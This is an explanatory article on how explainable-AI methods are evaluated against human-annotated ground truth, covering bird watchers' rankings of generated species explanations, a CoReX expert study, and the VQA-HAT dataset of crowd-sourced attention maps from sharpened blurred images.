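# Human-annotated ground truth for evaluating explanations: expert rankings and crowd-sourced attention maps

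## What would count as a correct explanation

Explainable AI is a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use or inspect them. In this field, human-annotated ground truth is a standard that people supply and researchers treat as correct when they score an explanation. Two studies from 2016 show the main ways of getting such a standard for images. In one, bird watchers ranked sentences that explained a species classifier's output; in the other, crowd workers sharpened blurred photographs to uncover what they needed to answer a question. Comparison with a reference has since become very common. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the automatic measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, contained measures that compare an explanation with the one expected from a dataset's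 annotations or construction.

### Models, answers and explanations

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a grid of pixel values, and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is the prediction. A classifier for 200 bird species returns 200 scores for each photograph, even one with no bird in it.

In visual question answering (VQA), as Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) define it in *VQA*, a system receives an image and a free-form question about it and answers in ordinary language. Some questions need only counting, such as "How many bikes are there?" Others need background knowledge, such as "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", which a pair of glasses would help to answer. VQA models at the time typically chose from a list of common answers, whereas current vision-language models take images and text as input and generate their answers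 as text.

Explanations of these outputs come in two forms. The first is a sentence. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "western grebe", with the explanation that the bird has "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". The red eye matters most because a large bird with a white neck and a black back could also be a Laysan albatross. A sentence with only those features would describe the picture without explaining the label.

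The other form is a heat map, a coloured overlay that assigns a number to each part of the image and uses warm colours for high numbers. A model attention map shows weights from inside the model. Many networks contain an attention layer, which gives each region of the image a weight before the network combines the regions. An attribution map comes from a separate method that estimates how much each part of the image affected the output. An explanation can also combine a sentence with a heat map. The VQA model in *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) answers "no" to "Is this a healthy meal?", generates a sentence mentioning the hot dog and its toppings, and highlights the hot dog in the photograph.

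### Why there is no answer key

Anyone who knows birds can check the label "western grebe" against the photograph. Checking a VQA answer is messier, because people word their answers differently and sometimes disagree, but Agrawal and colleagues found a workable rule. They collected ten people's answers to every question and scored a model's answer by how many of the ten had given it:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

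An answer earns full marks if three people gave it and a third of the marks if one person did. The standard here also comes from people, but it concerns something they can see.

An explanation has to be checked against what happens inside the network. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes this difficulty as a contradiction. Ideally, researchers would compare each explanation with a list of the true importance of each feature to the prediction. But if anyone could extract that list from the model, the model would not be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same point about human judges, who would not need a model's explanations if they understood the model well enough to grade them.

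In one sense, researchers already have a complete record of the computation, because software can print every parameter of a network and every intermediate value for a given photograph. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, place the full list of parameters at one extreme of a trade-off, since it is entirely faithful to the classifier but far too complex for a user to understand. Researchers still lack a record in terms like "beak" and "water" that doesn't come from the explanation method under test.

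They can try to produce one by experiment. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score on an image $x$, and $x \setminus S_j$ for the same image after someone has removed a component $S_j$, say the beak. The importance of that component is then the drop in the score:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Removing the beak from a real photograph leaves a hole, and whatever fills the hole may itself change the score. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) avoid this problem by using artificial data. They build on an earlier dataset, FunnyBirds, whose computer-drawn birds are made of separate parts, so a researcher can remove the wings without leaving a hole. Artificial data is the main exception to the lack of ground truth for explanations, but it covers only models of such data.

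Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". It can refer to the features that make the label correct, such as the red eye that distinguishes a grebe, or to the features that influenced a particular model's output, which may include some that have nothing to do with grebes. People who annotate a photograph don't see how the model processed it, so their marks are at best ground truth in the first sense.

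### Two ways of asking people

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) divides human evaluation by whether people see an explanation before they give their opinion.

Annotators who see the explanations act as judges. They look at the image, the model's output and one or more finished explanations, then choose the best, rank them all, score them or correct the mistakes. This allows a direct comparison between competing methods, and a judge can approve a good explanation that nobody would have thought of beforehand. But the verdicts apply only to the explanations that were judged, and seeing an explanation may sway the judge towards it. Each new model or explanation method requires another round of judging.

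The cost of human judgments depends on who the judges are. Colin and colleagues asked crowd workers to predict a classifier's outputs after studying its explanations, and put the cost of testing one more method at only about $50 per scenario. Experts cost more, but some tasks need them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of a heat map for the label "bullmastiff". People who know little about dogs may rate a map highly because it covers features any dog has, and not notice that it ignores the features that distinguish the breed. Different groups of judges may also score differently, so scores from separate sessions are hard to compare.

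The alternative is to collect a reference in advance. People see the image and the correct label, or the question, and mark the evidence without seeing any explanation. Mohseni and Ragan had ten participants outline the area that mattered most for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs, then added the outlines together into a weighted mask. They compared this with the output of LIME, an attribution method that hides patches of an image and records how a classifier's output changes. Precision, the share of LIME's highlighted pixels that people had also marked, was 0.39. Recall, the share of people's marked pixels that LIME had highlighted, was 0.58. Researchers can repeat the comparison with newer methods on the same photographs without recruiting more participants.

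The masks can be reused only for those 100 photographs and the task of recognising the object in them. In VQA, even the same photograph needs a new map for each question. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), people given blurred images sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and racket when asked which game was being played. Evaluators must also choose how to measure an explanation's distance from the reference, and Akhavan Rahnama warns that this choice can change which explanation scores best.

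Explanations written as sentences are even harder to evaluate, because two good ones may share few words. Park and colleagues computed how closely their 2018 model's sentences matched sentences that people had written. Because automatic scores do not always follow human preference, they also asked three judges per example whether the model's sentence was better than, worse than or equivalent to the human one.

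### What an explanation is an explanation of

So far "explanation" has meant two different things, which Hendricks and colleagues distinguish with two sentences about the grebe. "This is a western grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification, which explains why the label fits the visible evidence. "This is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is an introspective explanation, which describes how the network arrived at the label. They chose to generate justifications, which they thought were more useful to people without a background in computer vision.

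An explanation's form does not show whether it describes how a model reached its answer or justifies that answer to a reader. In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) built a model with two attention layers, one for answering and one for writing a justification. When asked what a person is doing, the model answers "skiing" for two different photographs. In both, the answering layer puts its weight on the skis and the legs, while the justifying layer puts its weight elsewhere, on things the justification mentions, including the snowy surroundings. Both layers produce heat maps, but only the answering layer's map shows the weights behind the answer.

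Park and colleagues drew a practical conclusion about evidence. To develop introspective explanations, a researcher needs the model and some data. To evaluate justifications, a researcher also needs examples of how people justify the same decisions, and so they collected some. This seems right, and it gives human annotation a proper job. A justification is addressed to people and concerns things people can see, so their view of it counts. They have no comparable authority over what happened inside the network. (People's accounts of their own decisions have a similar weakness, as the same paper notes: they do not always match the reasoning that came first.)

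Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing explanations with human highlights or by asking people directly. These are the two ways of using annotators described above, so on this account both measure plausibility.

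An invented example shows how much the two properties can differ. A classifier has learned from photographs in which grebes nearly always float on lakes and other birds nearly always stand on land. It labels a photograph of a grebe on a lake "grebe" with a score of 0.95. Replacing the lake with grass lowers the score to 0.20, while painting over the beak lowers it only to 0.94. The formula for importance therefore gives the lake 0.75 and the beak 0.01.

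Now suppose that the explanation is "because it has a pointed yellow beak", with a heat map that highlights the beak. A bird watcher would approve of it. An annotator who had outlined the evidence in advance would probably have outlined the beak, so the heat map would also be close to the reference. The explanation is plausible by either method, and it is a sound justification, since the bird does have that beak and grebes do look like that. But it is false as an account of the classifier, which relied on the lake. A heat map that highlighted the lake would be faithful, yet it would do badly with both the bird watcher and the outline. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that, in tasks that combine images and language, a model can reach the same conclusion as a correct explanation in a different way.

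Colin and colleagues worked with a real classifier like this, which told huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, rather than by the animal. The harm comes when a reader mistakes a justification for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They suggest this may be the worst case.

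*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same vocabulary to the step-by-step reasoning that current vision-language models write out along with their answers. No one has yet found the missing record. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers assess through proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

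### The assumption behind the human standard

Human annotations could still provide evidence about faithfulness if a good model used the same evidence a person would. If an annotator outlined a bird's beak, for example, the beak would also be what affected the model's score, and an explanation that highlighted an area far from the outline would probably be wrong about the model.

For some tasks, it is reasonable to assume that a model uses the same evidence as people. A model probably can't count bicycles reliably without using the parts of the image that contain them. But it can answer "yellow" to a question about the colour of a banana without using the image at all. Agrawal and colleagues knew of such shortcuts and told question writers to ask only questions that required the image. Colin and colleagues call the assumption erroneous, citing earlier work on classifiers that exploit accidental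 patterns in their data. Akhavan Rahnama objects that studies comparing explanations with human ones never check whether the model and the people solve the task in the same way.

If they do not, a low score is ambiguous, which Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem. For example, Mohseni and Ragan took LIME's precision of 0.39 as a sign that it had highlighted irrelevant regions. But the classifier may equally have relied on some of those regions, in which case LIME was right to highlight them. The participants' outlines don't show which reading is correct. Looking at the heat maps does not help much either. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people faced with an unexpected explanation cannot confidently tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

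One could instead defend the human standard as a requirement for models. A classifier that recognises grebes by the water will fail on a grebe on land, so its users have good reason to want one that relies on the bird itself. But a low score then counts against the classifier, not against the explanation, which correctly showed that the classifier relied on the water.

The problem is clearest when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human-provided labels to test faithfulness, partly because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. For example, the classifier might label the grebe a "Laysan albatross" when annotators, who know the right species, have marked the red eye. A faithful explanation of the mistake might highlight the white neck and black back, which fit both birds, and it would score badly against the annotators' marks.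 When Park and colleagues asked judges to compare their 2018 model's sentences with human ones, they used only examples that the model had answered correctly.

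## Bird watchers ranking five explanations of one photograph

Hendricks and colleagues tested a system that writes explanations for a bird classifier's labels. They asked two experienced bird watchers to judge its sentences, because a reader who doesn't know a species would not notice when an accurate description leaves out the feature that sets it apart. They give the example of a bronzed cowbird explained as "nearly all black with a short pointy bill", which is correct but omits the bird's distinctive red eye.

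### The birds and the two criteria

The photographs came from Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011, or CUB, a dataset of 11,788 images of 200 North American species, many of which look very similar. An earlier project involving two of the paper's authors had collected five written descriptions of each image, mentioning details such as a cone-shaped beak or a black face patch.

Hendricks and colleagues say a good explanation must be true of the particular photograph (image relevance) and mention what distinguishes the species (class relevance). A caption can be accurate but leave out the distinguishing features, as with the cowbird. A field-guide definition can include distinguishing features that the photographed bird lacks. Downy woodpeckers often have a red spot on the head, for example, but one of the paper's two photographs of the species shows a bird without one.

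The system had to use written descriptions to learn which features are distinctive, but the descriptions only sometimes named those features. People had not written them as explanations, and some who described a bronzed cowbird did not mention its eye.

### Five systems for writing the sentence

The classifier, which labels 84% of CUB photographs correctly, reduces each image to 8,192 numbers just before it predicts a species. A second network uses those numbers and the predicted species to write a sentence one word at a time.

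Two signals train this sentence generator. The relevance loss, $L_R$, is low when the generator gives a high probability to the words that people actually used about the photograph, so minimising it teaches the generator to imitate human descriptions. The other signal is a reward for distinctiveness. It comes from a separate sentence classifier, which reads a sentence without the photograph and guesses the species. If $C$ is the species and $\tilde{w}$ is a sentence that the generator has just written, the reward is the probability that the sentence classifier gives to that species:

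$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

"This is a white bird with grey wings" would earn little, because it fits several species. A human description of a mostly black bird with "a small red and yellow portion in its wing" scored 0.99 for the red-winged blackbird. Training then minimises

$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

where the expectation is over sentences that the generator might write, and $\lambda$ sets how much distinctiveness counts against imitation. The sentence classifier is a rough instrument. It named the right species for only 22% of the human descriptions it had not seen before, though guessing would manage 0.5%.

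The bird watchers compared the full system with four simpler ones. The names are the paper's own.

| System | Receives the photograph | Receives the species label | Trains with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | no | no |
| Definition | no | yes | no |
| Explanation-label | yes | yes | no |
| Explanation-discriminative | yes | no | yes |
| Explanation (full system) | yes | yes | yes |

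The definition system never receives the photograph, so it writes the same sentence for every bird of a species.

### What the bird watchers preferred

Hendricks and colleagues drew 91 test images at random and gave the bird watchers the five sentences for each. The bird watchers ranked the sentences from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by how well they explained the species. The table lists the average ranks beside the automatic scores.

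| System | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank (1–200) | Bird watchers' mean rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |
| Definition | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Description | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-discriminative | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |

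METEOR counts the words, including synonyms, that a sentence shares with the human descriptions of the same photograph. CIDEr counts shared phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. Class similarity is the CIDEr score against all the descriptions of the species. Class rank repeats that comparison for each of the 200 species and records where the correct one ranks. Lower is better for the two ranks, and higher is better for the rest.

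In the preprint, Hendricks and colleagues name the description system as the runner-up, but their table ranks the definition system second. The published conference version has the same ranks and corrects the text to "definition".

The full system comes first on every measure. Below it, the bird watchers' ranking differs from the automatic scores, most of all for the explanation-discriminative system, which is second on METEOR, CIDEr and class similarity but last with the bird watchers. The paper's examples suggest a reason, though nobody tested it. For one bronzed cowbird, this system wrote "a red eye and a white beak", while the full system wrote "a red eye and a pointy black beak". Both mention the distinguishing red eye, but bronzed cowbirds have black beaks. One wrong colour barely lowers a score based on matching phrases, but a bird watcher may well rank the whole sentence last because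 of it.

Hendricks and colleagues remark that the bird watchers' preferences resemble the class relevance scores. The remark is right for class rank, which puts the systems in the same order as the bird watchers did except for swapping the bottom two, but it overstates the resemblance for class similarity.

### How much 91 photographs can establish

The paper reports only the averages, without separate results for the two bird watchers, a measure of how far they agreed or a significance test. The calculations in this part are therefore rough and do not come from the paper.

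If the bird watchers had ranked the sentences at random, a system's average over $n$ independent rankings would have an expected value of 3 and a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, because the numbers 1 to 5 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. The value of $n$ is unclear. If the bird watchers divided the images between them, there were 91 rankings and the standard error is about 0.15. If each ranked all 91, there were 182 rankings and it is about 0.10. However, 182 overstates the number of independent rankings, because two people who look at the same five sentences do not give independent verdicts.

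The full system's 2.78 is then 1.5 or 2.1 standard errors better than chance. For the gap between two systems the standard error is $\sqrt{5/n}$, which is 0.23 or 0.17. (The variance is 5 and not 4 because two sentences can't share a rank.)

| Comparison | Gap in mean rank | In standard errors, 91 rankings | In standard errors, 182 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and definition | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
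| Explanation and description | 0.33 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Explanation and explanation-discriminative | 0.44 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Chance could easily produce the gap between first and second place. The last row looks more convincing, but it compares the two extremes out of ten possible pairs. The Nemenyi test, a standard correction for picking the largest gap, would require a gap of at least 0.45 even with 182 rankings. A Friedman test, which checks whether the five averages are further apart than random ranking would make them, gives a p-value of about 0.38 for 91 rankings and 0.08 for 182, neither of which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

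A mean rank of 2.78 means that the full system's sentence beat a rival's in about 56% of pairings, compared with 50% if the bird watchers had no preference. The preference may be real, but it is slight. A researcher would need around 2,000 rankings to detect a true gap of 0.14 four times out of five.

The best-supported pattern is that the three systems given the species label did better than the two that were not, with average ranks of 2.89 and 3.17. That gap is 1.8 or 2.6 standard errors. The preprint mentions this pattern, but the published version leaves it out. If the ranking is evidence of anything, it is that knowing the species helps a system write an explanation that bird watchers like.

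Some of the noise may come from duplicate sentences. The paper shows the output of all five systems for seven birds, and for three of those birds the definition and explanation-label systems produced the same sentence. Hendricks and colleagues do not explain how the bird watchers ranked duplicates.

The published version adds a test with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Five workers read a generated sentence and chose which of two photographs it belonged to, and the researchers counted an image as correct if at least four chose the right one. That happened for 56% of 200 images with explanations and 52% with descriptions. Random guessing would meet that threshold about 19% of the time, so both kinds of sentence helped workers identify the photograph. But the difference between them is eight images, which is again less than one standard error.

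### What a bird watcher's approval covers

Ranking only compares the five sentences with each other, so one has to come first even if all five are wrong about the bird. The bird watchers had no way to record that none was acceptable.

The definition system's second place is more troubling because the system never receives the photograph and can only give general facts about the species. If bird watchers rate such sentences about as highly as ones written from the image, a system could rank well without describing the photograph at all. Hendricks and colleagues also trained a definition system with the distinctiveness reward, which raised its class similarity from 42.60 to 48.8, ahead of every system except the full one, but they did not have the bird watchers rank this version.

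The full system also relies on the label. In an experiment that appears only in the preprint, Hendricks and colleagues kept the photograph and changed the label. When they labelled a cliff swallow or a Baltimore oriole as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, the generator described colours that were not in the picture. The photograph still had some influence, since the generator described the yellow-orange oriole as red and yellow.

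It is also unclear whether the sentence explains the classifier's decision. The generator receives the classifier's label and its 8,192 numbers, but training never compares the sentence with whatever determined the label. All the feedback comes from human descriptions and from the sentence classifier, which takes only text as input. The bird watchers would therefore have had no reason to rank the sentences differently if the classifier had identified grebes from the surrounding water.

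The system can also produce a reasonable-sounding sentence for a wrong label. Hendricks and colleagues report that when the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, the explanation described a spotted brown and white bird with a long pointed beak. They note that the sentence fits the image and shares features with the definition of a cactus wren.

They reply that they claim only to justify the label, not to describe how the network reached it. That is fair as far as the ranking goes, but the introduction to the published paper also suggests that explanations could help people understand a network's mistakes and improve classifiers. A justification can't do that on its own. The sentence about the cactus wren lists what the photograph has in common with wrens, but a developer would still need another way to find out why the classifier confused the two birds. The paper's conclusion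 leaves that to future models that look "deeper" into the network.

### Checking each phrase against the photograph

In 2018 part of the same group returned to the problem of sentences that owe more to the label than to the image. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, observe that if a feature is common in a species, a generator can learn to mention it without looking at the photograph. Their remedy is a phrase-critic, a model that scores how well a sentence fits the image. It works in four steps:

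1. The 2016 generator writes 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. A simple grammatical rule cuts each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A grounding model, which had already learned from a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled regions, finds the part of the image that best matches each phrase and gives the match a score.
4. The phrase-critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one number, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest number, after discarding any that are not fluent enough.

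To train the critic, the researchers took true descriptions and spoiled them, for example by changing "red head" to "black head". If $S^p$ is the critic's score for the true sentence and $S^n$ its score for the spoiled one, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ S^n - S^p + 1)$$

which falls to zero only when the true sentence wins by at least one point. Spoiled sentences worked better than sentences borrowed from other photographs, because a borrowed sentence was often either obviously wrong or accidentally right.

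The researchers also changed the evaluation, asking Mechanical Turk workers rather than experts whether each phrase was visible in the photograph. They did this for 2,000 images and accepted the answer that at least two of three workers gave. Unlike a ranking, this question can show that every candidate is bad. The baseline took the most fluent of the 2016 generator's sentences, and every phrase was judged visible in only 52% of cases. The bird watchers had ranked different sentences, but those came from the same kind of generator, so there is some reason to worry that the best of five could be poor.

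With the phrase-critic, the share of fully correct sentences rose to 62%. (Those figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 60% and 51%.) The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%. This could happen if the mistakes were concentrated in fewer sentences, or if the critic favoured sentences with fewer phrases to get wrong.

The regions also give the reader something to check. In a separate question, workers found explanations more informative with boxes drawn around the regions in 41.9% of cases and equally informative in 49.3%. The boxes are least reliable for the eye, where bird watchers would most want them, because a red eye distinguishes both the bronzed cowbird and the western grebe. CUB marks the position of body parts with points, and the marked beak fell inside the critic's beak box 96% of the time, but the marked eye fell inside the eye box only 57% of the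 time.

The workers could not judge whether a visible feature distinguishes the species. If they confirmed that a cowbird is nearly all black with a short bill, the sentence would count as fully correct. The 2018 study therefore measured the first of the two criteria much better than the 2016 ranking had, but did not ask people about the second. The boxes also do not show where the classifier found its evidence, because the grounding model draws them from the phrase and the photograph alone. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this and call the explanations rationalisations.

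A later paper, *Generating visual explanations with natural language* (Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2021), joins the two parts into one system. It reports that the system's explanations can help people decide whether to accept or reject an AI system's decision, which is closer to what a user needs than a ranking is.

### Ornithologists and the explanations from CoReX

The closest successor to the 2016 ranking is a study of CoReX, a method that Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) present in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*. Unlike the sentence generator, CoReX starts from inside the classifier. It extracts the visual concepts that contributed most to an output, such as a spout and a handle, and then learns logical rules about how they are arranged, for example that an object is a teapot and not a vase because the spout is to the right of the handle. The rules agreed with the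 classifier's outputs in more than 98% of cases on photographs of faces, teapots and vases, and on medical images. This agreement does not prove that the rules and the classifier use the same evidence. But when the researchers blocked the concepts in the rules, the classifier's performance usually fell, although it stayed the same on some image sets.

The expert study used CUB again. Two members of a Bavarian bird conservation association and a biologist trained in species identification, all with more than 20 years of experience, helped prepare the material. Four other people ranked the explanations. Three had experience identifying or counting birds, and the fourth was a professional bird photographer. They practised the task first, then worked independently.

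The classifiers had to tell pairs of similar species apart. One separated Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows, and the other separated Brewer's and rusty blackbirds from red-winged and tricolored blackbirds. The raters put four kinds of explanation in order of usefulness, this time with 4 for the best and 1 for the worst:

- a heat map of the concepts
- a verbal explanation, which a template produced from the logical rules
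- the heat map and the verbal explanation together, which is CoReX's own format
- the official description of the species

There were 64 explanations to rank, 32 for each family of birds, which makes 16 sets of four.

Unlike the 2016 paper, this one reports inter-annotator agreement, meaning how closely different people's verdicts on the same items match. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.70 for the sparrows, 0.18 for the blackbirds and 0.44 overall. Finzel and colleagues use a scale on which anything below 0.67 is low, so only the score for sparrows is above that level. The same four people, given the same instructions, agreed fairly well about one family of birds and hardly at all about another, so it is hard to guess how well the two bird watchers of 2016 agreed.

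The combined explanations and the official descriptions scored higher than heat maps or verbal explanations alone. Finzel and colleagues conclude that the experts clearly preferred the combined format. "Clearly" seems too strong, because there were so few sets, agreement was so uneven, and the result appears only as a chart, without a significance test. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the combined explanation includes both the heat map and the verbal explanation.

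The experts scored the official descriptions above heat maps that came from the classifier itself, even though the descriptions contain nothing about the photograph or the classifier. In 2016 the definition system finished second, although it was the only system that never received the photograph. Both studies are small, but in both, people who know birds gave good marks to accurate general statements about the species. This suggests that a ranking by usefulness partly measures how well a text teaches bird identification, which is a sensible thing to want from an explanation but is also something a field guide provides.

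### Recent bird studies without a ranking

Some newer bird studies evaluate explanations without asking people which is best. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), participants sorted 20 birds into species by reading generated sentences, without seeing the birds. The researchers chose five species that share some features (two are yellow and three have black wings) but also have distinctive traits, such as a red crest. A sentence that is true of several species fails because the reader can't tell which one it describes. The test needs no experts because each answer is either right or wrong.

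*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations that users can interact with, recruited 24 people, 12 with high expertise in birds. Participants rated their own expertise, and a birding course or some experience was enough to count as high. An "expert" in this study may know much less than the people who ranked the CoReX explanations, so expert judgments from different studies are not interchangeable.

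An evaluation can also use no human judges. *MAviS* (2026) presents a conversational assistant for questions about birds and scores identifications automatically with a written prompt. The prompt lists seven criteria, each marked from 1 to 5, including whether the species is correct, whether the answer reflects evidence from the image or sound recording, and whether it contains invented traits. None of the criteria covers whether the traits mentioned would distinguish the species from a similar one. An answer that correctly named a bronzed cowbird and described it as nearly all black with a short pointy bill could get full marks.

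## Crowd workers sharpening blurred images to answer questions

In 2016, Das and colleagues collected their reference in advance by having Mechanical Turk workers sharpen the parts of a blurred photograph that would help answer a question about it. This produced VQA-HAT, a public dataset of human attention maps. A human attention map is a grid over an image that records how much people used, looked at or marked each part for a task.

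### A mouse in place of an eye tracker

Tracking people's eyes is the obvious way to find out which parts of a picture they use, but it is expensive. In *SALICON*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2015) put the price of a laboratory eye tracker at $30,000 to $80,000, and noted that a typical dataset covered hundreds of images and tens of viewers. They used an ordinary mouse instead. The picture is sharp at the cursor and blurrier further away, much as human vision is sharpest at the point of gaze, so viewers have to move the mouse to whatever they want to see clearly.

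If $\theta$ is the distance from the cursor in degrees of visual angle, the relative resolution of the picture is

$$R = \frac{2.5}{2.5 + \theta}$$

which gives full resolution at the cursor, half at 2.5 degrees and a quarter at 7.5 degrees. Jiang and colleagues counted 7.5 pixels as one degree, so the resolution halves within about 19 pixels of the cursor, on a picture 640 pixels wide.

They first tested the method in a laboratory, where 16 people viewed 700 photographs for five seconds each and simply moved the cursor wherever they wanted to look. Then they had 60 workers on Mechanical Turk view each of 10,000 photographs. To make a map, they discarded the faster half of each person's cursor positions, which they treated as jumps between places, and pooled the rest. The pooled maps predicted where people's eyes would rest almost as well as other people's eye movements did, scoring about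 0.86 against 0.89 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. *TurkerGaze* (2015) objects to substituting a mouse for eye tracking because a mouse moves much more slowly than an eye. Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Saliency Revisited*, found that mouse data agree less from person to person than eye-tracking data do.

Das and colleagues kept SALICON's blurred images, mouse and online workers, but gave the workers questions to answer. SALICON's viewers had no question, so each photograph has one map, pooled from 60 people, whereas each VQA-HAT map is specific to a photograph and a question. Jiang and colleagues had expected their SALICON method to extend to tasks with instructions, but Das and colleagues also changed how the sharpening worked. In SALICON, the sharp area moves with the cursor and the picture blurs again behind it, but the areas a VQA-HAT worker sharpens stay sharp.

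Because of these changes, SALICON's good match with eye tracking can't be assumed for VQA-HAT. SALICON compared free exploration by mouse with free exploration by eye, which gives little evidence about what people sharpen when they have a question to answer.

VQA-HAT is closer to an older kind of experiment, whose history is traced in *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017). In 2001 Gosselin and Schyns covered pictures with a mask, made holes in it at random, and recorded how well people could still categorise what they saw. In 2013 Deng and colleagues blurred the pictures and let people choose where to put the holes, in a game that penalised them for revealing more. These experiments test whether a person can do the task with what is visible, and Das and colleagues used the same test to choose between versions of their interface.

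### From strokes to a map

A worker started with a low-resolution version of the photograph. Das and colleagues left it partly recognisable so that workers had a rough idea of the scene and could choose sensibly where to sharpen. The worker then held down the mouse button and dragged the cursor over part of the picture, and each pass sharpened that part a little more.

A hypothetical worker is asked, "Which game is being played?" She rubs once over a pale shape at the edge of the blurred photograph and sees that it is a bench. She then rubs repeatedly over the arm and racket of a figure in the middle, stopping when she can make them out. Her map has a low value on the bench, a high value on the racket and nothing on the untouched background. Das and colleagues give no formula for converting strokes into values, but they present the map as a record of what the worker sharpened.

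The values therefore reflect how much blur the worker removed, which is not quite the same as how much a region mattered. A worker probably needs more passes to read small lettering on a shop sign than to recognise a large red ball, even if each is enough to answer its question.

### Three versions of the task

Das and colleagues tried three interfaces, which differed in how much they told the worker.

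In the first version, workers saw the blurred image and the question, sharpened what they wanted and typed an answer. This version is the most natural because workers are actually answering the question, but it often produced incomplete maps. The paper's example is a photograph of three players with the question "How many players are visible in the image?" A worker sharpens an area that seems to show the players, counts two, answers "2" and never finds the third. The worker has no way of noticing that the map is missing part of the evidence. Some workers also sharpened large areas lightly in search of something relevant, which Das and colleagues call exploratory attention.

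Workers often gave wrong answers to counting questions and to yes-or-no questions such as "Is there ...?" In the VQA dataset, Agrawal and colleagues found that about 38% of questions about photographs had yes or no as the answer and another 12% had a number, so up to half of these questions could have been affected.

The second interface also showed workers the correct answer. They now had to sharpen as few regions as possible while making the image clear enough for someone else to answer the question. A worker who knows that there are three players and has found two will keep looking for the third. According to Das and colleagues, this fixed the failures with counting and yes-or-no questions.

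Knowing the answer helps workers less when the answer is "no", a difficulty the paper does not discuss. If the question is "Is there a dog?" and there isn't one, no single region contains the evidence. The worker would have to sharpen every place where a dog could be, which conflicts with the instruction to sharpen as little as possible.

In the third interface, workers also saw the original photograph at full resolution. In principle this should have produced the most accurate maps, because nobody had to search. But workers had to imagine what a person without the original would need, which Das and colleagues describe as counterintuitive. Knowing what a half-sharpened shape shows may also make it hard to judge how recognisable it is.

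### Could other people answer from the sharpened parts?

To choose between the interfaces, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened images to a second group of people and asked them the questions. If a map revealed too little, this group should get the answer wrong. The scores below are percentages on the VQA accuracy measure.

| What the first group of workers had | Second group's accuracy |
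|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2 |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7 |
| Blurred image, question, answer and original image | 71.2 |
| No sharpening task: the second group saw the original image | 80.0 |

The second interface performed best, so Das and colleagues used it for the whole dataset. People who saw only the regions that workers had sharpened with it, with the rest still blurred, answered the questions nearly as well as people who saw the whole photograph clearly.

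Zero is the wrong starting point for reading these scores, because people can guess many answers. Agrawal and colleagues had asked people to answer VQA questions with no image at all, and they scored 40.8%. If that figure also holds for the questions in this study, the original photographs added 39.2 points and the images from the second interface added 37.9, or about 97% as much. The first interface reaches 88% and the third 78%. These percentages are rough, since the questions and the people were different. (With the image, Agrawal and colleagues' participants scored 83.3%, not 80.0%.)

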